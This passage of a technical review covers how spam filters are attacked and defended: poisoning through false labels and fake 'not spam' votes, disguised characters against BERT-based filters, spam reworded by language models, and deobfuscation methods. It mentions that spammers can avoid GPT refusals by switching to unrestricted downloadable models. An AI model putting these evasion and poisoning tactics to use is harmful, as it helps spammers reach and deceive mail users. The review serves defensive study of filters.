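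A linear filter would recover more easily. Suppose the disguise hides every feature the filter has learned to use, so that the message's spam probability starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, three false labels lower the new token's weight from 0 to about −0.15, and three correct ones raise it to about 0.01. The filter then learns as fast as if the attack had never happened, because it stores only the current weight and not a count of past labels.

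No published experiment appears to test poisoning a filter and then sending it reworded spam. The numbers above follow from the formulas, and nobody has measured them on a working filter. They assume that the service counts every report equally and accepts reports from new accounts.

Two studies come fairly close. Tang and Li tested their language-model filters against added words and against what they called data poisoning. However, they ran the two tests separately, and their poisoning consisted of training a filter on one public collection and testing it on another, so no attacker chose any of the training messages.

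*SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both real poisoning and disguised characters on one filter for text messages, but again separately. The filter learned from spam that people had posted on social media, and the simulated attacker posted harmless messages containing a brand name as if they were spam. When these made up 1 percent of the spam examples, the filter blocked up to 54 percent of other harmless messages containing the name, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. This supports the first half of the sequence, since a small number of false reports attached the wrong label to a chosen word. However, the attacker was trying to get harmless messages blocked, and Li and colleagues assumed that no attacker could put many false examples into the training data for harmless messages.

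### Disguised characters in text messages

The filter in *SpamDam* uses BERT, which splits an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces from its vocabulary. A new spelling therefore becomes a string of odd fragments, but the filter can still use the words around them. Without an attack, the filter caught 99.5 percent of spam.

Li and colleagues took 250 spam messages in 14 languages and made up to five changes to each, none of them visible to a reader. A search program chose where to put the changes by checking the filter's output. Inserting control characters that delete text from the display worked best, getting 6.8 percent of messages past the filter with one change and 20 percent with five. Characters that reorder the displayed text got 16.8 percent through, and look-alike letters 8.4 percent. Invisible characters had no effect. The three successful methods worked on English and Spanish messages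 but never on Chinese or Indonesian ones.

Li and colleagues then added 1,125 messages disguised with these three tricks to the training data. The success rates fell to 4.8 percent for deletion, 4.4 percent for reordering and zero for look-alike letters. As in Lowd and Meek's experiment with padded spam, the filter recovered well against the kinds of change it had trained on. Li and colleagues did not test the retrained filter on a new kind of disguise.

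### The 2025 comparison of attacks on neural networks

The broadest comparison of disguises with other changes to the text is the one by Hotoğlu and colleagues. They trained six neural networks on 80 percent of each of three public collections and attacked them with altered versions of the remaining mail. The networks were:

- an LSTM, which reads words in sequence
- an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives some words more weight than others
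- a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns
- a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer
- a transformer trained from scratch
- DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that has already learned from a large body of text

The character-level attacks changed 30 percent of the letters in selected words by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing them. The word-level attacks deleted words or replaced them with synonyms, antonyms or a marker for an unknown word. The strongest method of choosing words used the LSTM to estimate how spammy each one was. The table gives results for the Enron collection, with 3,247 ham and 3,497 spam messages in the test. Its last two columns compare errors before the attack and after inserting characters.

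| Filter | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, characters inserted | Accuracy, words deleted | Ham blocked, before and after | Spam missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 64.4% | 65.4% | 39 → 2,395 | 58 → 4 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 79.9% | 80.5% | 34 → 1,353 | 28 → 4 |
| Convolutional | 98.9% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 40 → 1,529 | 34 → 15 |
| Dense | 98.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 37 → 1,389 | 71 → 3 |
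| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.4% | 85.7% | 82 → 917 | 109 → 67 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 63.7% | 81.3% | 162 → 2,379 | 19 → 71 |

Swapping letters did less harm, leaving accuracy between 73 and 90 percent. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it by at most 3.5 points. When the researchers added a typical ham sentence to spam and a typical spam sentence to ham, accuracy fell to between 54 and 88 percent.

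The last two columns show that nearly all the new errors from inserted characters were blocked ham, although Hotoğlu and colleagues attribute the losses to spam getting past the filters. The thesis behind the paper, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, 2024), gives the class counts for the SpamAssassin collection. Ham outnumbers spam there by almost three to one, so there is no doubt which columns refer to which class.

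Five of the six filters let less spam through after the attack than before it, although disguising spam words should have let more through. The attack was supposed to change the spammiest words in spam and the most innocent words in ham, but the experiment may have confused the two classes when selecting words. The sentence-level results also suggest this, because adding a spam sentence to ham made most of the filters miss more spam. In any case, spammers can't edit other people's legitimate mail, so the large drops in accuracy don't show what a spammer would gain from disguised spelling.

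In a more informative set of results, the researchers chose which words to alter by replacing each one in turn with the unknown-word marker and measuring how much the LSTM's output changed. Inserting characters into the chosen words modestly increased the share of spam that each filter missed, from a range of 0.5 to 3.1 percent across the filters to a range of 1.4 to 6.3 percent.

Replacing the same words with the unknown-word marker simulates a perfect disguise against a filter with a fixed vocabulary. The dense network then missed 48 percent of spam, up from 2 percent. The LSTM missed almost none, but blocked 36 percent of ham. SpamBayes treats an unknown word as neutral, but a neural network may learn to associate unknown words with either spam or ham.

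The disguises in this study were also unlike real leetspeak. The program inserted random letters without checking that people could still read the result, turning "localhost" into "loscahblhost". The filters deleted all digits and punctuation before analyzing a message, so "m0rtg@ge" and "m0rtg4ge" would both have become "mrtgge". A report of either spelling would therefore have helped the filters catch both.

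Earlier studies disagree about how well disguises work. According to the review in the same paper, a character-level attack called DeepWordBug reduced accuracy on Enron mail from 99 to 40 percent. Ozkan and colleagues found that disguised and split words had little effect on naive Bayes filters and support vector machines, but that adding or substituting whole words harmed them much more.

### Spam reworded by language models

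A spammer can avoid strange spellings by saying the same thing in other words. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues proposed replacing spam words with synonyms. Language models can now rewrite the entire message.

Reworded text is harder for a filter to learn than disguised spelling because its words also appear in ham. Suppose "financing" has appeared in 5 spam and 20 ham messages and so scores 0.21. Nine more reports of spam containing the word would raise its score only to 0.41, while nine reports would raise a newly invented spelling from 0.5 to 0.95. Raising the score of "financing" also makes the filter more likely to block legitimate mail about loans.

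Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to make old spam less aggressive and replace spam-like words while keeping all links. They then ran the results through SpamAssassin. One set of messages had nearly all the original headers, and another had only a few basic ones. Both sets included only messages that the filter had caught before the rewording.

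| Method | Delivered with original headers | Delivered with minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing spam-like words from a list of over 750 | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 (0%) |
| Rewording the whole text with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

The 73.7 percent figure in the paper's summary comes from a small and unusual group. Removing most of the headers had got 1,902 of 2,091 messages past the filter before any rewording. The 9.4 percent figure is closer to what a spammer might achieve with ordinary mail, although the original headers were about twenty years old and might have been easy to recognise as spam.

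Josten and Weis acknowledge that the age of the messages and the choice of filter could explain part of the result. They ran SpamAssassin with its default settings and describe no training on labelled mail. The results may therefore reflect the program's fixed rules more than learned word scores, and they can't show how quickly a filter would adapt to reworded spam.

Cost is unlikely to stop spammers, since rewording a message cost about 0.17 cents and they can send each version to thousands of people. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused roughly a fifth of the requests, and the newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95 percent. A spammer could avoid refusals by using a downloadable model without such restrictions.

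Other tests found that rewording helps messages get past filters. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and several simpler classifiers on reworded phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) summarises the result as a substantial drop in accuracy. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 96 percent to 78 percent on spam written by ChatGPT.

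Hotoğlu and colleagues tested their six filters on 500 spam and 500 ham messages that GPT-3.5 had written from scratch. Five of the filters caught between 5.6 and 7.6 percent of the spam. DistilBERT caught 98 percent, but it also blocked 56 percent of the ham. All six had trained on the Enron collection, so these failures may have as much to do with the age and subjects of the training mail as with the way a language model writes. The study did not include a comparison with recent messages written by people, which would help to separate these explanations.

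### Old filters on newer spam

Training a filter on older messages and testing it on later ones measures the combined effect of new disguises, wording and subjects. Li and colleagues trained four versions of their text-message filter on spam collected up to different dates. The table shows how much of the later spam each version caught.

| Training spam up to | First quarter of 2020 | First quarter of 2022 | First quarter of 2023 |
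|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60.3% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| 2015 | 52.3% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| 2018 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 2021 | In training period | 99.9% | 100% |

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of the two oldest versions to ageing, but both did better on spam from 2023 than on spam from 2020, and the 2018 version lost almost nothing over four years. The source of the training data more likely explains most of the gap. The 2012 version learned from a single collection with 747 spam messages, all in English. The 2018 and 2021 versions also learned from spam posted on Twitter and Weibo, in many languages, and the later test messages came from the same two sites. The table leaves out false positives, so it doesn't show whether the newer versions blocked more legitimate messages.

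The decline was also modest in a test on email. *AURA* (2026) presents a threat detector and tests it on two collections of unwanted mail from 2015 to 2025. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.986 on mail like its training data. On the collection of real phishing emails, the score was above 0.953 for every year from 2017 to 2021 and between 0.925 and 0.939 for 2022 to 2025. The paper links the later drop to more convincing web addresses and messages written with the help of language models, but doesn't test either explanation separately. The ham in both collections came from Enron and was over a decade older than any of the phishing, so the test measures how well the detector recognises new phishing but not how well it would treat new legitimate mail.

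## Experiments in reading disguised words

A filter that counts words treats a spelling it has never seen as neutral, so a newly disguised word doesn't help it detect spam until people report the spam. The filter could avoid that delay by identifying the original word, which researchers call deobfuscation.

Converting the word back would also weaken the false reports described earlier, in which an attacker labels a new spelling as ham before the campaign starts. If the filter counts "m0rtgage" as a separate word, three such reports lower its score from 0.5 to 0.125. If the filter converts it to "mortgage" first, the three reports are added to the 100 spam and 20 ham messages that already contain that word, and the score falls only from 0.83 to 0.81.

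But conversion takes computing time, and it can garble words that nobody disguised.

### Searching a dictionary for the likeliest original

Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, built a program that takes a line of disguised text and finds the most probable original. A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves through a series of unseen states and produces visible symbols along the way. Here the states are positions in the words that the sender meant, and the symbols are the characters in the email. The program works as follows:

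1. It stores 45,475 English words as a tree in which words with the same beginning share a branch, as "act", "actor" and "actress" do. The tree has 110,919 states. The probability of each branch depends on how common its words are in email.
2. Each step to a new letter normally produces one character, which may be the letter itself or a substitute such as "0" for "o". The model can also stay on a letter and produce an extra character, or move on without producing any. These moves account for inserted and missing characters.
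3. A formula gives the probability that a particular character stands for a particular letter.
4. A search procedure called the Viterbi algorithm looks for the most probable path through the tree for the whole line, including where each word begins and ends.

For a character O and a letter X, the formula in step 3 is

P(O | X) = exp(Σ λₖ · fₖ(O, X)) / Σ exp(Σ λₖ · fₖ(O′, X))

The outer sum in the denominator runs over all the characters O′ that could have appeared instead. Each fₖ measures one kind of resemblance, such as whether O and X are the same character, look alike on screen or sound alike, and λₖ is the weight of that resemblance. Lee and Ng learned the weights from 160 lines of spam they had transcribed by hand. That is too little text to count how often each character replaces each letter, but enough to estimate how much each kind of resemblance matters. The model can therefore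 accept "<" as a "c" even if the training lines contain no example of that substitution.

For "m0rt gage", the search starts at the root of the tree, where the "m" makes words beginning with that letter more likely. The zero looks like an "o", so words beginning with "mo" keep most of the probability. After "r" and "t", the candidates include "mortal", "mortar", "mortgage", and "more" with a wrong last letter. The space could mark the end of a word or be junk inside one. The remaining four characters complete "mortgage" if the space is junk, but "gage" has to be a word of its own if the space ends a word.

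Some invented numbers show how the search chooses a reading. Suppose "mortgage" makes up one in 10,000 words of email, a zero stands for "o" 2 percent of the time, and a stray space appears 1 percent of the time. The reading "mortgage" then has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 100 million. For "more gage", suppose "more" is one word in 500, "gage" is one in 10 million, and "t" stands for "e" once in 1,000 times. The zero must stand for "o" in this reading too, so its probability is five million times lower.

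Lee and Ng tested the model on 606 lines of real spam containing 849 disguised words. It recovered 796 of them, or 93.8 percent. It did best on inserted characters and wrong spacing, at about 96 percent each, and recovered about 91 percent of words with substituted characters or misspellings.

Information about what letters look and sound like helped the model only a little. A version that only checked whether two characters were identical recovered 86.7 percent of the disguised words. Adding three simple facts about inserted junk, such as how often it is punctuation, raised this to 93.1 percent. Adding all the measures of shape and sound raised it by another 0.7 points.

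### Damage to ordinary words

In the same test, the model garbled 210 of the 3,956 words that nobody had disguised, an error rate of 5.3 percent. These figures come from subtracting the disguised words from the totals for all 606 lines, in which the model got 4,542 of 4,805 words right. More than half of the 210 errors were on words missing from the dictionary, which the tree therefore could not produce. The model turned "corvette" into "corbett", "scathing" into "scratching" and "panasonic" into "pan sonic".

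Lee and Ng also tried a version that can spell out an unfamiliar word letter by letter, using the frequencies of letter pairs in English. It misread 145 ordinary words, or 3.7 percent, but recovered slightly fewer of the disguised ones (92 percent). It still misread half of the words that were not in the dictionary.

Lee and Ng argued that such errors would hardly affect a spam filter, because most spam words are in the dictionary or easy to add, and they never saw the model turn a harmless word into a spam word. But all their test lines came from spam, and the errors could do more harm in legitimate mail, where unusual names and technical terms are often the best evidence that a message isn't spam. At an error rate of 5.3 percent, the model would misread about 11 words in a 200-word email.

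Suppose SpamBayes scores a legitimate message using five words, three names at 0.1 each and two other words at 0.7 each. The message scores 0.13, so the filter classifies it as ham. If the model turns one of the names into a neutral word, the score rises to 0.25, and the filter marks the message "unsure". If the model does this to all three names, the score rises to 0.77.

Training the filter on converted text would undo some of this harm. "Kournikova" would usually come out as "our nikolai", and "nikolai" would gradually become evidence of ham. However, the model also turned "dieting" into "editing", which would mix the counts of a word common in spam with those of an ordinary one. The filter could instead skip converting any word it has already seen in ham, but then an attacker could protect a disguise from conversion by getting it labelled as ham first.

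Speed was a bigger obstacle at the time. An exact search handled about 10 characters a second, and a version that dropped unpromising paths handled 240. At the faster rate, a 2,000-character message takes more than eight seconds, so a service receiving ten million such messages a day would have needed about 1,000 machines. Lee, Jeong and Choi, in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (2007), greatly reduced the number of states by grouping those with the same character probabilities, and report similarly high accuracy. Computers are also much faster now, so the 240 characters a second is no longer a useful guide to how many machines a service would need.

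### Cheaper ways to match a disguise

Many filters have used hand-written patterns, called regular expressions, that each match many spellings. A pattern for "mortgage" might accept "0" for "o", "@" for "a" and any punctuation between letters. It would catch all 19 million punctuated spellings counted earlier but miss "morgtage". Lee and Ng tested patterns from CMOScript, a generator used with SpamAssassin, on 12 disguised words. The patterns missed six and worked particularly badly on words with added or missing letters.

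Someone also has to keep writing new patterns. A language model could do some of this work, but in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), one such system's rules for malicious email tended to find fewer messages than human-written rules. The system's rules were narrower because it wrote each one from a single email.

Another method is edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. "M0rtgage" is one change from "mortgage". But the scrambled spelling "mrogtgae" and the ordinary word "mortal" are both three changes away, so a cutoff that caught the first would also flag the second. In the slides for their 2006 talk, Sharma and Lewis rated edit distance as fast but only 75 percent accurate.

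They used a measure of similarity that ignores the order of the letters. It divides the number of letters that two words share by the total number of letters in both, counting the shared ones once. Compared with "mortgage", "mrogtgae" scores a perfect 1, while "mortal" scores 5 / (8 + 6 − 5), or 0.56. Their detector of disguised words combined this measure with the word's length, its digits and symbols, and whether it was in a dictionary. In a test on 67,907 disguised and 250,000 ordinary words, it classified about 97 percent correctly, compared with the 79 percent it would have got right by calling every word ordinary.

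When Sharma and Lewis added the detector to Proofpoint's filter, missed spam fell by half with almost no new false positives. The gain in overall accuracy was small because the filter already caught more than 99 percent of spam.

A filter can decode look-alike letters from other alphabets with just a lookup table. *Fighting unicode-obfuscated spam* (2007), by Liu and Stamm, describes a prototype for SpamAssassin that converts similar-looking characters to a common form before the usual rules run, so a Cyrillic "a" and a Latin "a" count as the same letter. A lookup table works less well for digits, because "1" can stand for "i" or "l" and usually just means one.

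Sørensen and Larsen (2008) combined a similar conversion with repairs for scrambled and misspelled words. Their program, WordAdjust, raised the average SpamAssassin score of deliberately disguised spam by 56 percent. SpamAssassin normally blocks a message at 5 points, so a 56 percent increase would get a message with 4 points blocked but leave one with 3 points just below the limit. The higher average therefore does not necessarily mean that the filter caught 56 percent more of this spam.

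### Filters that read characters instead of words

The filter in Bratko (2006), *Fighting spam with data compression models*, processes text as characters rather than words, so it doesn't need to restore disguised words. A compression program saves space by predicting each character from the ones before it and giving likely characters shorter codes. Bratko trained one such model on spam and another on ham. The filter classifies a new message as spam or ham according to which model gives its text the higher probability.

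The model in this filter predicts each character from up to six preceding ones, using fewer if the sequence is new. If the spam model has trained on "mortgage" but never "m0rtgage", it predicts the zero and the next letter or two poorly, but by the second half of the word it can use familiar sequences such as "rtg" and "tgag" again. A word-counting filter would have learned nothing about "m0rtgage" from "mortgage". Punctuation between all the letters would break up the familiar sequences, at least until the model had trained on a few examples.

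Bratko's filter did very well in the 2005 TREC evaluation, on 318,482 messages:

| Filter | Error across all thresholds (lower is better) | Spam missed when 0.1% of ham is blocked | Spam missed when 0.01% of ham is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression model | 0.051 | 3.78% | 19.81% |
| CRM114 | 0.115 | 3.46% | 29.30% |
| SpamBayes | 0.172 | 9.10% | 77.77% |

These were ordinary collections of mail, so the test doesn't show how much of the advantage came from disguised words. Bratko's colored examples show the model picking up typical character substitutions, but also useful patterns in the headers.

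The next table compares the methods. The accuracy figures come from different tests and measure different things, so they can't serve as a ranking.

| Method | Accuracy | Speed | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary search (Lee and Ng) | Restores 93.8% of disguised words, misreads 5.3% of ordinary ones | 240 characters a second in 2005 | Adding new words to the dictionary |
| Hand-written patterns | Caught 6 of 12 sample disguises | Fast | A new pattern for each new trick |
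| Edit distance | 75%, according to Sharma and Lewis | Fast | A list of words to protect |
| Detector of disguised words (Sharma and Lewis) | About 97% of words classified correctly | Fast | A list of 727 often-disguised words |
| Mapping look-alike letters | Exact for the characters in the table | One lookup per character | Adding new look-alikes |
| Compression model (Bratko) | Misses 3.78% of all spam when 0.1% of ham is blocked | Two predictions per character, one from each model | Only the usual training |

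### Later tests on leetspeak

Naive Bayes filters misclassified emails containing leetspeak or accented letters. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) tried to fix this in *Enhancing the Naive Bayes Spam Filter Through Intelligent Text Modification Detection* with a program that combines keywords, word meanings and machine learning. They report that it raised accuracy by over 200 percent compared with SpamAssassin. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so SpamAssassin must have been right less than a third of the time in their test. A filter that did that badly on ordinary mail would be useless, so the test probably consisted mostly of spam that SpamAssassin was likely to miss. The gain on a normal mix of mail would be much smaller.

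In *Deobfuscating Leetspeak With Deep Learning to Improve Spam Filtering*, Vélez de Mendizabal, Vidriales and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network often used on photographs, to recognise which letter a symbol resembles from an image of it. They tested it on four collections of text that they had created, and concluded that it was useful for decoding leetspeak. They published the collections and the training images because earlier work on the problem was scarce and, in their view, rudimentary. The approach extends Lee and Ng's idea of comparing shapes, and may work better than their comparison of pixels. But recognising shapes doesn't help with missing or scrambled letters.

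In *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2023), Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues built a detector that marks disguised words and identifies the type of disguise, but does not restore the original words. They found no suitable collection of labelled disguises, so they wrote a program to create one. It picked out the most important words in news commentary, web pages, talks and Wikipedia articles, then disguised them by replacing letters, inserting punctuation or swapping syllables. The program produced about 271,000 training texts and 34,000 test texts in five languages.

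A single detector trained on all five languages had an F1 score of 0.813 in English and 0.891 in Italian, compared with 0.783 and 0.706 for separate detectors for each language. It had the most trouble with swapped syllables, which contain no unusual characters. The same program created the disguises for training and testing, so the scores don't show how well the detector would handle tricks the program can't produce. The study also didn't measure how much the detector would help a spam filter.

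### Google's text encoder in Gmail

The best evidence from a large mail service concerns RETVec, a program that turns each word into numbers for a neural network to use. Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, designed it at Google to withstand typos and deliberate disguises. It needs no dictionary:

1. It takes the first 16 characters of a word and writes the Unicode number of each as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 digits.
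2. A small neural network compresses these into 256 numbers.
3. During training, the network learns to give a word and its misspelled versions similar numbers. The training words came from 157 languages, with random insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps.

Replacing the Latin "a" in "mortgage" with a Cyrillic one changes only 4 of the 384 digits, and replacing the "o" with a zero changes 6. Inserting a character is more disruptive because it shifts everything after it. The researchers found that the binary code alone worked poorly on insertions and that the small network helped a lot.

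Researchers compared RETVec with other encoders in a model that sorts news stories by topic. Three programs attacked each version of the model by altering characters. On average, 71.3 percent of the attacks succeeded with SentencePiece, a common encoder that splits words into pieces, and 44.8 percent succeeded with RETVec. With RETVec's binary code alone, 45.6 percent succeeded, so nearly all the extra resistance to these attacks came from reading characters directly.

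The researchers then replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in one of Google's spam-filtering models. At a threshold where the model blocked 0.8 percent of ham, the new version caught 38 percent of the spam that the old one had missed, but this raised the catch rate by only about 0.51 percentage points. These figures imply that the old version missed about 1.3 percent of spam and the new one about 0.8 percent.

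Google (2023) announced the result as a 38 percent improvement in Gmail's "spam detection rate". This can't mean that Gmail catches 38 percent more spam, because it already caught almost 99 percent. The announcement also reports a 19.4 percent drop in false positives and an 83 percent drop in the model's use of Google's specialized AI processors. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that missed spam fell by nearly 18 percent. This may be consistent with the 38 percent figure, because the trial held false positives constant and used the whole improvement to catch more spam, whereas the working service may have divided it between catching more spam and blocking less legitimate mail.

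Unlike most of the laboratory tests, this trial used real mail and measured both kinds of error. But RETVec also handles many languages better than the encoder it replaced, and Google did not report separate results for disguised spam, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to leetspeak.

### Reading the message as it appears on screen

A program can also avoid many tricks by analyzing the message as it appears to the recipient. *VBSF* (Hossary and Tomasin, 2025) converts each email into an image and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text back. Two classifiers then analyze the text, a neural network analyzes the image, and a final classifier combines their results.

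This removes disguises that exist only in the message's code. A word split by invisible HTML tags appears whole, hidden filler text disappears, and OCR will usually read a Cyrillic "a" as a Latin one. But "m0rtg@ge" looks the same in the image as in the code, so it still needs one of the other repairs.

The test used 4,009 ham and 3,800 spam messages, mostly from the old Enron and SpamAssassin collections. Reading the text by OCR raised the accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier from 94 to 96 percent, and that of a support vector machine from 80 to 96 percent. However, the text-only versions worked on the raw HTML, so part of the gain may come from removing the code, which a filter can do without creating an image. Hossary and Tomasin added disguises to only a few samples.

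The complete system was 98.3 percent accurate. Its reported false positive rate of 1.2 percent and false negative rate of 0.5 percent add up to the total error of 1.7 percent, so they appear to be shares of all messages. If so, the system blocked about 2.3 percent of ham, which is far too much for a mail service.

### Language models as readers

Large language models have seen leetspeak in their training text and can often read it without having the words repaired first. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman, Basta and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on text messages. Given no examples, GPT-4 blocked 0.2 percent of ham but missed 14.3 percent of spam. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 missed 1.6 percent of spam but blocked 52.6 percent of ham. Mixtral did best after further training on labelled text messages, with 98.6 percent accuracy and both error rates below 2 percent.

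The researchers also made disguised versions of 300 spam messages. Some had one character changed in each common spam word, and others had invisible characters or look-alike letters. Most of the models withstood these changes without further training. Some did not, but further training made them more resistant. The one-character changes were milder than real examples from Lee and Ng's spam, such as "mo>rtglage", but the models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably read disguised text better.

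Smaller classifiers built on language models remain easier to fool. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alike letters on a detector of AI-written text that uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Replacing 5 percent of the characters, or about 14 per text, let 13 percent of the texts escape detection. Replacing 20 percent let 41 percent escape, and replacing more had no further effect. Like many spam filters, this detector splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary.

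Large chat models also fail to identify some disguised characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to make coursework questions hard for AI systems to answer. Popular models recognised many look-alike characters and replaced them with the originals, so the researchers asked the models about individual characters until they found some that people could read but the models couldn't identify, including a version of "7". A spammer could search for characters in the same way.

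Cost matters more for a filter than for a spammer, because the filter has to examine every message separately. Josten and Weis's figure of 0.17 cents for rewording a message in 2024 is a rough upper limit on the cost of reading one, which should be lower because the model only has to answer "spam" or "ham" and prices have fallen since then. At 0.17 cents per message, a service that receives ten million messages a day would pay $17,000 daily.

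The service could save money by sending the language model only the messages that a cheaper filter can't confidently classify. If these made up 1 to 5 percent of the mail, as SpamBayes's unsure messages typically do, the daily cost would be between $170 and $850. But the cheaper filter may confidently classify well-disguised spam as ham. The earlier message with four disguised words scored 0.12, which is ham to SpamBayes, so the language model would never receive it.

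### Which repairs work on a new disguise

Methods that depend on a hand-made list miss whatever the list doesn't cover until someone updates it. New look-alike letters get past a Unicode table, and new kinds of misspelling get past a pattern. Sharma and Lewis's list leaves out words of four letters or fewer, so their detector has nothing to compare "l0an" with.

Lee and Ng's model handles new symbols better because it matches them by resemblance, and it can combine several tricks in one word. But it depends on its dictionary, so it would turn a disguised version of a new brand name into some other word. RETVec has no dictionary and can handle new spellings of new words. Its weak points are the 16-character limit and the division into words. If a spammer puts two hyphens between each pair of letters in "mortgage", the first 16 characters only reach "mortga". If the spammer uses spaces instead,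 RETVec receives eight separate letters, whereas Lee and Ng's search could still join them.

Since these weaknesses differ, a filter could display the message as an image to remove hidden code, convert look-alike letters, and then search for the remaining disguised words. None of these studies tested that combination. Recording which words had been disguised would also help, because the disguise is itself evidence of spam.

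Most of these experiments used a fixed set of disguises, so they don't show what happens when spammers respond to the repairs. The attacks on RETVec are a better guide, because the attacking programs chose their changes by checking the target model's output. Almost 45 percent of those attacks still succeeded. A spammer can also avoid all these repairs by rewording the message in ordinary language, which leaves no disguised words to restore.

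## False "not spam" reports observed in webmail services

Spammers can try to get a shared filter to accept their mail unchanged by opening accounts and marking it "not spam". Hearn (2014), who had spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team, explained in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* that a service that learns from its users' reports needs a great many users, so accounts have to be free, which lets spammers open them too. Hearn added that such false reports were "not a theoretical problem".

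### How the votes reach the filter

Microsoft (2010) explained the method in a blog post about spammers who had targeted Hotmail, its webmail service:

1. The spammer hires people to open a large number of accounts.
2. The spammer sends spam to those accounts, and the filter puts it in their junk folders.
3. The hired people open the junk folders and click "Not Spam".
4. After enough clicks, the filter treats the content as legitimate.
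5. The spammer sends it to the rest of Hotmail's users.

The votes in step 3 meet little opposition because the message is in the spam folder. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a system in which users can report a message as spam if it reached the inbox and as "not spam" if it went to the spam folder. Honest users who find spam in the spam folder therefore have nothing to report. The attacker may be the only person voting on the message until step 5, when it starts to reach inboxes and honest users can report it.

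False votes can lower the weights of the words in a message, as in the example with 17 false labels, but they can also improve the sender's reputation. Hearn says Gmail's reputation scores run from 0 for a source that sends only spam to 100 for a perfectly good one. If a sender has a score of 70, Gmail considers about 30 percent of its mail spam. Each score is a moving average of users' reports and the filter's own verdicts, and the reports count for much more so that users can correct the filter.

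That extra weight also helps an attacker. Suppose one report counts as much as 50 automatic verdicts (an invented figure), and the filter has classified 10,000 messages from a domain as spam. If no users have reported any of them, the domain's score is 0, and just 200 false "not spam" reports would raise it to 50.

False "not spam" reports help a spammer more when they improve the sending domain's reputation than when they make a particular wording look legitimate. The domain's reputation still counts after the spammer rewrites the whole message, while reports for one spelling of a disguised word stop helping once the spelling changes. Gmail made this tactic harder by also scoring other features, such as the domains in a message's links, and letting the scores affect one another. A network address with no history got a bad score if it sent a link that Gmail had already identified as bad.

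### The Hotmail lawsuit

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen of Connecticut and several other people and companies over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on Hotmail. Scarrow (2010) wrote in the company's statement on the case, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* cites the complaint's allegation that the defendants moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes.

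With two million accounts, that would be one message per account every ten days. An honest user who occasionally checks the junk folder might mark messages "not spam" just as often, so the individual accounts may not have looked suspicious.

The accounts were also cheap. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reports that the complaint accused one defendant of supplying verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand, or $30,000 for two million. Another offered to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop programs from opening accounts, for as little as $2 per thousand.

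The false votes influenced Microsoft's staff as well as its filter. According to the complaint, an associate of Mizhen told Microsoft that the messages weren't spam and cited statistics showing that users had moved them to their inboxes. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the messages. It is unclear how much of the spam got through because the votes changed the filter and how much because Microsoft unblocked it.

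The defendants also allegedly joined two Microsoft programs under false pretences to get detailed data about their own mail. One of these, Smart Network Data Services, sent bulk mailers reports on how Hotmail users viewed their messages. Through these programs, the defendants could get some of the feedback that Lowd and Meek's simulated attacker had to get by sending thousands of test messages to a filter. Microsoft's blog post suggests that a spammer who abused Smart Network Data Services could send a few million messages before being caught, but this is an estimate of what was possible rather than a count of messages Hotmail delivered.

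All these reports come from the weeks after Microsoft filed the suit, so they contain only Microsoft's account. Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. Microsoft had sued Mizhen once before, in 2003, and that case ended with a $2 million settlement and a promise to stop spamming Hotmail users. Few such cases reach a ruling on the evidence. Of the 128 spam lawsuits that Microsoft (2007) had filed in the United States by May 2007, 48 had been settled, 42 had been dismissed without a judgment or settlement, and only 3 had ended in summary judgments.

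### Hijacked accounts that vote

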